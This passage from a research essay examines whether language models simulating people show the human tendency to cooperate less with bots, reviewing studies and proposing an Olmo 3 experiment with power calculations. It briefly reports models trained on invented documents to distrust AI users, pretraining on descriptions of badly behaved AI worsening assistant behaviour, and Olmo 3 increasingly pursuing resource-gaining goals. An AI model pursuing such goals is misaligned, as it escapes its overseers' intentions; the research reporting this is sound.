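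That paper's general conclusion is hard to reconcile with the post-trained models' success in one-shot games and lotteries. The largest losses it found were in reasoning and the psychology of language, so its result may not apply equally to every economic game. Base models are also harder to use. When Shapira and colleagues replaced the structured ending of their prompt with a looser one such as "Answer:", the probability that base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

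### Whether a machine has a mind

The leakage account holds only if post-training changes what a model implies about machines. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that it does. The researchers studied Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, all with safety training. They had each model rate, from 0 to 10, how much mind things such as chatbots, robots, animals and the ocean have, and compared the ratings with those of 500 people in the United States.

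The safety-trained models attributed less mind to chatbots and robots than people did. Kim and colleagues then removed the effect of the safety training and repeated the questions. The ratings rose by 2.3 points for chatbots and 2.1 for technology such as robots, putting both above the human averages. Ratings for other humans rose by only 0.7, a borderline result. The models also became more likely to claim to be conscious and to have a soul.

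Developers have a reason to train models not to claim feelings, since such claims can mislead vulnerable users, but the training seems to have had much broader effects. The safety-trained models also attributed less mind to animals and natural things like the ocean than people did, and expressed less belief in God than they did after the intervention. If training about chatbots can affect a model's view of the ocean, it could plausibly affect a simulated person's view of a bot.

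The intervention left the rest of these models' post-training in place, so the ratings afterwards don't measure what pretraining alone produces. A separate comparison within Llama 3 8B included the base version, in which the representations of safety and of attributing mind to non-human things were almost unrelated. After post-training they opposed each other, which supports the idea that post-training created the link.

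The study is limited as evidence here because its three models are small, date from 2024, and had no persona. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether role-play makes the ratings more human-like. They also write in their discussion that the models over-attributed mind to technology even before the intervention, which contradicts the averages they report.

#### Why less mind need not mean less cooperation

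People's behaviour suggests that a model could deny that bots have minds without treating them worse. In the main experiment of Makovi and colleagues, most Helpers shared with a bot, although few people think that bots feel a need for money. Some may have shared out of habit, or because they think that a decent person shares.

Different beliefs about a bot's mind can also have opposite effects. A player who believes that a bot can suffer has a reason not to exploit it, but one who believes that it has its own goals may trust it less, because it might pursue them at the player's expense. A player who thinks that a bot has neither feelings nor goals might cheat it without guilt in the trust game, where it has already cooperated, but still cooperate with it in a stag hunt, where a simple program seems a reliable partner.

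Removing the effect of safety training did not significantly change the models' performance on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. A model could therefore predict a bot's next move well while denying that the bot can be hurt.

Post-training may also push ratings and play in different directions. Safety training lowers how much mind the model attributes to a bot, which could lead it to exploit bots more, while helpfulness training makes it more generous to any partner. Kim and colleagues did not measure play, so their result shows that some post-trained models rate bots dismissively, but not that bots earn less money as a result.

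### Learning about partners from text

The inheritance account also has a gap. It assumes that a model trained on descriptions of how a group behaves, without seeing any games, can treat members of that group differently when money is at stake. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested something close to this by training copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about people who use AI assistants.

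Four sets of documents were built from the same 1,625 situations and differed only in the users' main motive. One set described researchers using AI to review the literature for the public's benefit. Another described them using it to hide contrary evidence and mislead funders. The other two sets described people advancing their careers honestly or simply finishing the task.

The models then played a trust game adapted from Xie and colleagues, in which the partner was a person, a regular user of AI assistants, or an AI agent. When the partner had no record, models trained on the benevolent documents sent more to people and AI users than models trained on the exploitative ones, with a smaller difference for AI agents. In another version, where the partner had treated ten previous players generously, the models trained on exploitative documents sent $7.30 to a partner labeled a person and $3.70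 to one labeled a user of AI assistants. Those trained on benevolent documents sent about $8.60 to either.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from descriptions alone to treat a labelled group worse. Few descriptions were needed, at least to change stated beliefs. When exploitative documents made up only 1% of the training text, the models endorsed the documents' account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text. Writing about unreliable chatbots and treacherous robots could plausibly teach a machine penalty in the same way.

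Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on the model drifting away from its Assistant character. When they limited drift along the axis that Lu and colleagues had found, the amounts sent hardly changed. In these models, then, the attitude to partners was largely separate from how Assistant-like the model was, so a persona prompt that suppressed the Assistant might leave such an attitude in place.

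The experiment also shows that a model's stated expectations may reveal little about how it plays. With the generous partner who used AI assistants, both groups of models expected to get about $15 back if they sent everything, yet one group sent $8.60 and the other $3.70. Without any record, both groups sent more than the original model, even though the models trained on exploitative documents scored lowest on a questionnaire about trust.

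In one comparison, models trained on exploitative documents favoured a machine over a person. After ten exploitative exchanges, they sent a person $0.08, but they sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record controlled the return. Their training had made them wary of people, and a device has no bad intentions. Human writing contains far more about dishonest people than about dishonest bots, so it isn't obvious that learning from it would produce an overall machine penalty.

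This experiment differs from pretraining in several ways. Kumar and colleagues gave a post-trained model a concentrated set of documents that all made the same point, while pretraining mixes many opinions. The documents were about people who use AI, not about bots. The models had no human persona, so they were probably playing as assistants that had read bad things about their users. Some results changed when the researchers repeated the work with another model, OLMo, but it also sent a stranger more money after the benevolent documents ($3.40 against $1.10).

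Text about machines can affect how an assistant behaves as well as how it views other machines. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, varied the material about AI in the pretraining data. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, the assistant behaved worse when the data included more descriptions of badly behaved AI, and better when it included more descriptions of well-behaved AI. Opinions about AI that seem to leak from the Assistant may therefore have started in pretraining, which makes inheritance and leakage even harder to tell apart.

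No published study appears to have compared the base and post-trained versions of one model while changing the partner's label from human to bot. Shapira and colleagues compared the two versions but did not vary the label, and Kumar and colleagues varied the label only in post-trained models. In the trust games, GPT-4 shows the clearest difference between partners labeled human and partners labeled bot, but outside researchers cannot test whether that difference was already present in the base model because OpenAI has not released it.

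## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Comparing base and post-trained models under different partner labels requires a model whose developer has published both versions. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good candidate because its developers released every stage of its training along with the training data, as *Olmo 3* (2025) explains. Researchers could have each version play the same one-shot prisoner's dilemma, varying the role the model plays and what it reads about its partner, and give people the same text.

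### Stages, roles and labels

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Training stage | Base; instruction-tuned, on examples of good answers; preference-tuned, on pairs of answers of which one is better |
| Role | A human subject with an ordinary persona; an AI assistant playing as itself |
| Partner label | "A human"; "a bot"; "the other player", with a meaningless code word |

Crossing these gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 cells. The code-word version follows Metzgar's control, with "human" as the session's code word in half the runs and "bot" in the other half.

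The human group has only three cells, one per label, because people don't need a persona. To avoid deceiving participants, the researchers could match some with an earlier participant's recorded decision and others with a program that cooperates equally often.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists downloadable versions of Olmo for all three stages, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and a final version after reinforcement learning. The final version is worth testing too, because a behaviour can rise and then fall during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 pursued goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources. The rate rose from 25% after instruction tuning to 38% after preference tuning and 46% partway through reinforcement learning, then ended below 25%. Comparing only the first and last of these versions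 would have missed the rise.

According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, the developers built the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version on one they had already trained to reason at length. A change from the base model could therefore come from the reasoning training or the instruction tuning. Repeating the experiment on OLMo 2, the previous generation, would help separate the two, because it has the same three stages without the reasoning version.

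*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing study, but it compares training stages, not partner labels. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds, using base, instruction-tuned and further-trained versions from seven model families. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma where the models could see the previous 40 rounds, the base models cooperated about 54% of the time, the instruction-tuned models 14% and the further-trained models 10%. Post-training can therefore push cooperation towards 0% as well as towards 100%, and a difference between partner labels is hard to detect near either limit.

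Their base models also cooperated between 53% and 54% of the time, regardless of how much a donation benefited the other players. Models choosing at random would produce similar figures. The new experiment should therefore include a change that ought to affect any player's choices, such as a much larger reward for defecting. If the base model's cooperation rate still doesn't change, then finding that it cooperates equally with players labelled as humans and as bots would not be evidence about its attitude to bots.

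The results would apply only to one-shot games. In a public goods game, the further-trained models of Liu, Du and colleagues contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the instruction-tuned ones when they made a single decision, but 0.8 points less often when they played repeatedly.

### What each account predicts

Because of the ceiling effect, researchers should compare the stages in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of cooperating) as well as in percentage points. If post-training multiplies the odds of cooperating with every partner by the same factor, the gap in log-odds stays the same. The table shows what each account predicts for the post-trained model, assuming the base model cooperates less with bots.

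| Account | Simulated human's cooperation with "a human" | Simulated human's log-odds gap | Assistant's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | About the same as in the base model | About the same | Need not resemble the simulated human's |
| Flattening | Higher | About the same, although the gap in points shrinks | Generous to both partners |
| Leakage, dismissive of AI | About the same | Larger | Cooperates less with bots |
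| Leakage, favourable to AI | About the same | Smaller, or reversed | Treats bots as well as humans, or better |

All the accounts predict no gap for the code words. If the base model has no gap and the post-trained model has one, inheritance and flattening are both wrong for that model, because there was no gap for post-training to keep or shrink.

The assistant role tests for leakage. If the simulated human's gap moves towards the assistant's at each stage, the assistant's opinion is probably affecting the persona. The base model can also play an assistant if the text introduces one. If that assistant already treats bots differently, the opinion came at least partly from pretraining.

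Post-training might also teach a model to treat all partners alike, which would shrink the log-odds gap without giving the model any special opinion of AI. Adding two more labels, such as "a person from your town" and "a person from another town", would help separate these explanations. Training in impartiality should also shrink the gap between the two new labels, while a favourable opinion of AI should not change it.

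A post-trained model with no label gap might have stopped distinguishing bots from humans, or it might still distinguish them without acting on the difference. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a similar mismatch when models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers could use the models' activations to tell the two kinds of text apart, but the models' own answers were poor and often reversed, and on average post-training made them worse. Applying the same kind of classifier to the partner label at each stage could show whether the distinction survives after the gap in cooperation has gone.

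### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the simulated human subjects cooperate at these rates. All the percentages are invented.

| Model | With "a human" | With "a bot" | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 48% | 12 | 0.49 |
| Post-trained | 85% | 84% | 1 | 0.08 |

Post-training has removed 11 of the 12 points. The number of independent decisions needed in each cell to detect such a difference is roughly:

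*n* = 7.84 × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the cells) ÷ difference²

Here *p* is the cooperation rate in a cell, and *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much individual decisions vary. The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For the base model's gap, the calculation is:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ 0.12² ≈ 267

The change in the gap between the two models involves all four cells:

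*n* = 7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.84 × 0.16) ÷ 0.11² ≈ 487

The second number is larger because the difference is slightly smaller and all four cells add noise. Even with 487 decisions per cell, the post-trained model's gap would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The researchers could conclude that the gap had shrunk, but not that it had disappeared.

Researchers would still have to check whether a ceiling effect explains the smaller gap. The log-odds of a 60% cooperation rate are ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.41, and the log-odds of 48% are −0.08, so the base model's gap is 0.49. The post-trained model's log-odds are 1.73 and 1.66, a gap of 0.08. If post-training had only made the simulated subjects more generous to everyone, the gap would have stayed at 0.49. The subjects would then have cooperated with bots about 78% of the time, 7 points less than with humans.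 A ceiling effect can therefore explain a fall in the gap from 12 points to 7, but not the full fall to 1.

Testing the change in log-odds takes more data than comparing rates in percentage points. The variance of a cell's log-odds is approximately 1 ÷ [*n* × *p*(1 − *p*)], which grows as the rate approaches 100%. Detecting the fall from 0.49 to 0.08 with the same reliability takes about 1,100 decisions per cell. With 487, the chance of detecting it would be slightly under half. Researchers should plan for the larger number because the log-odds test is the one that separates flattening from the other accounts. Filling 18 cells would take about 20,000 decisions, which requires little compute with models of this size.

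In the example, the higher cooperation with humans fits flattening, but the smaller log-odds gap does not. The most likely explanation would be general generosity combined with either a favourable opinion of AI or training to treat all partners alike. The assistant's choices and the two extra labels would help decide between the last two.

### If the model already knows the experiment

A model might recognise the prisoner's dilemma, recall that people cooperate less with machines, and give the published result without simulating anyone. Researchers can measure recognition directly. *CogGym* (2026) gave models the anonymised materials of 175 experiments and asked for the title, authors and year of each study. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) named the paper and the claim, asked the model for the effect size, and flagged answers within 0.05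 standard deviations of the published figure. Both checks would work here, although a base model would need the question written as a document to complete, such as an unfinished reference list.

A model that recognises a study does not necessarily reproduce its findings. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) scored simulations from 0 to 1 on how likely they were to support the same conclusions as the human data. In a trust game, DeepSeek V3.2 identified the source in 95% of runs but scored only 0.29, and GPT OSS 120b identified it in 65% but scored only 0.35. In a study of how people judge intentions, GPT OSS 120b identified the source in 5% of runs and scored almost 1. Rewording the materials of these two studies, or removing names from them, lowered the average score by at most about 0.05.

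This is somewhat reassuring, but the recognition test covered only two models and two studies. The machine penalty may also be easier for a model to recall than the details of a trust game, because the penalty can be stated in one sentence.

A stronger test changes the game so that a memorized answer no longer fits. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers diverged from people's when a small change in wording greatly changed the meaning. This was true even of Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, a lone defector earns $5 and mutual cooperation pays each player $3. Lowering the $5 to $2 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which the human label gap was smaller. A model should cooperate more after this change if its choices depend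 on the payoffs, but may not if it is repeating the familiar result.

Because the training data are public, researchers can also search them for the original instructions and summaries of the findings. The most reliable safeguard is to register the models' predictions before collecting any human data, as Bafna and colleagues did with their survey. Even then, the models may still have learned the general finding in training.

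### If the prompt reveals the hypothesis

The purpose of even a new experiment may be easy to infer from its prompt. A prompt that stresses the persona's humanity and then says the partner is a bot suggests a study of how people treat bots. Xie and colleagues' instruction to forget being an AI probably made the contrast more obvious. A better prompt would introduce the persona as an ordinary person, show only one label, and mention the partner's type once.

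The researchers could draw less attention to the label by placing it among other facts about the partner, such as how many games it has played. They should add only a few, because extra details can also determine the decision. When Gui and Toubia gradually added details about simulated customers, predictions first improved and then got worse. In another test, they stated the price of a competing product, and simulated customers bought a drink only if it cost no more than that product.

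After the main experiment, the researchers should show the same text to fresh copies of the model and ask what the study is testing. Human participants can answer the same question at the end of their session. If the gap appears only with wordings that make the hypothesis easy to guess, it is probably a response to the researchers rather than to the partner.

Gui and Toubia recommend revealing the experimental design to the model, and doing so reduced GPT-4o mini's average error in predicted purchase rates from 0.53 to 0.40. But their second prompt also changed the model's assigned role from a customer to "an expert in predicting customer behavior", which may account for some of the improvement.

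The experiment could add a condition that reveals the design to the model and asks it to predict the results as an expert. If the model predicts a machine penalty in this role but shows none as a simulated subject, that would count against a simple lack of knowledge as the reason for the missing gap.

### Names, transcripts and repeated samples

Metzgar changed the partners' names along with their labels. To avoid this, the researchers could give every name both labels, so that "Casey" and "Unit 7" would each be labeled human in some runs and a bot in others. The label gap would then be the difference between a name's human and bot runs, averaged across names.

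The prompt format is harder to keep the same, since a base model needs a document to continue. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues, used transcripts of whole experimental sessions, with the instructions, stimuli and participant's responses in order. It presented personas as interviews, in which the interviewer asks the participant's age and the participant answers "35". A transcript like this would work for all three stages.

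The researchers should also run every version in the conversation format that post-trained models normally use, as Shapira and colleagues did. If the post-trained model shows a gap in the transcript but not in conversation, the conversation format may be leading it to answer as the assistant instead of as the human subject. The researchers should also swap the order and the letters of the two options, in case a model prefers the first option or a particular letter.

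Researchers have to find a working prompt format by trial and error, and they may be tempted to keep the wording that produces the expected gap. Aher and colleagues avoided this by adjusting their prompts only to raise the share of valid answers, and testing the hypothesis afterwards. Researchers could do the same with a few practice personas, then stop changing the wording and run the experiment on new personas.

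The sample sizes above also assume that the decisions are independent. Ten decisions from one persona are not ten different participants. A standard correction is:

effective sample = number of decisions ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Here *m* is the number of decisions per persona, and *r* is the correlation between decisions from the same persona. If 50 personas make ten decisions each and *r* is 0.5, the 500 decisions provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones.

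Researchers can fix this by using a different persona for each decision under a given label, and the same set of personas under every label. The personas could be built from the answers of real survey respondents. Xie and colleagues had 53 personas. With 53 decisions per label, in a yes-or-no game with rates like those of the invented base model, researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about 27 percentage points or more. If they take several decisions from each persona, they should resample whole personas when estimating uncertainty, much as Liu, Shang and colleagues resampled whole participants.

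However, adding more personas cannot compensate for testing only one model family. In six of the seven families in *Coopshift*, instruction tuning made cooperation fall more steeply when models could see a longer history, but the size of this effect varied greatly between families. Researchers would need to repeat a result from Olmo on models from other developers before treating it as a general effect of post-training.

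### Stricter tests

A simulated subject could pass all these checks and still react to bots in a general way that does not resemble any particular group of people. A harder test is whether American and Japanese personas differ as the human samples of Karpus, Shirai and colleagues did. Among second players in the trust game, the label gap was 31 points larger in the United States than in Japan. By the same formula, about 72 decisions per cell would detect a difference of that size. The difference in the prisoner's dilemma was 14 points, which would take nearly 390 decisions per cell to detect, so the trust game is the better choice.

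The personas should be identical except for nationality and matching details such as name and city. Running them in both English and Japanese would show whether the language matters more than the persona. The test might well fail, since nationality was among the personal details that barely affected prediction accuracy in the study by Binz and colleagues. That result is an average over many kinds of experiment, though, and nationality may matter more in this one.

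A model could also reproduce the right difference by drawing on a stereotype that Japanese people are fond of robots. The real Japanese participants did not favour the machine in either game, so Japanese personas that consistently preferred bots would be a caricature. Simulating participants from a third country before anyone has collected human data there would reduce the risk that the model is repeating a published result.

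Another test is whether the subjects' beliefs about their partners match their choices. Among the Americans in the 2021 prisoner's dilemma, those who expected cooperation cooperated 71% of the time with a human and 54% with an AI. The overall rates imply that those who expected defection cooperated about 17% of the time with either partner. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from people who expected cooperation. If as many people had expected cooperation from the AI as from a human, about 10 points of the 13-point gap would have remained.

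Simulated subjects should show the same pattern, with choices that depend on their expectations and a gap mainly among those who expect cooperation.

A model that has just written "I expect the bot to cooperate" may then choose whatever sounds consistent with that sentence. Half of the simulated subjects should predict first and half should choose first, and the human participants should be divided in the same way. A link between belief and choice that appears only in the model, and only when the prediction comes first, would be a product of the prompt.
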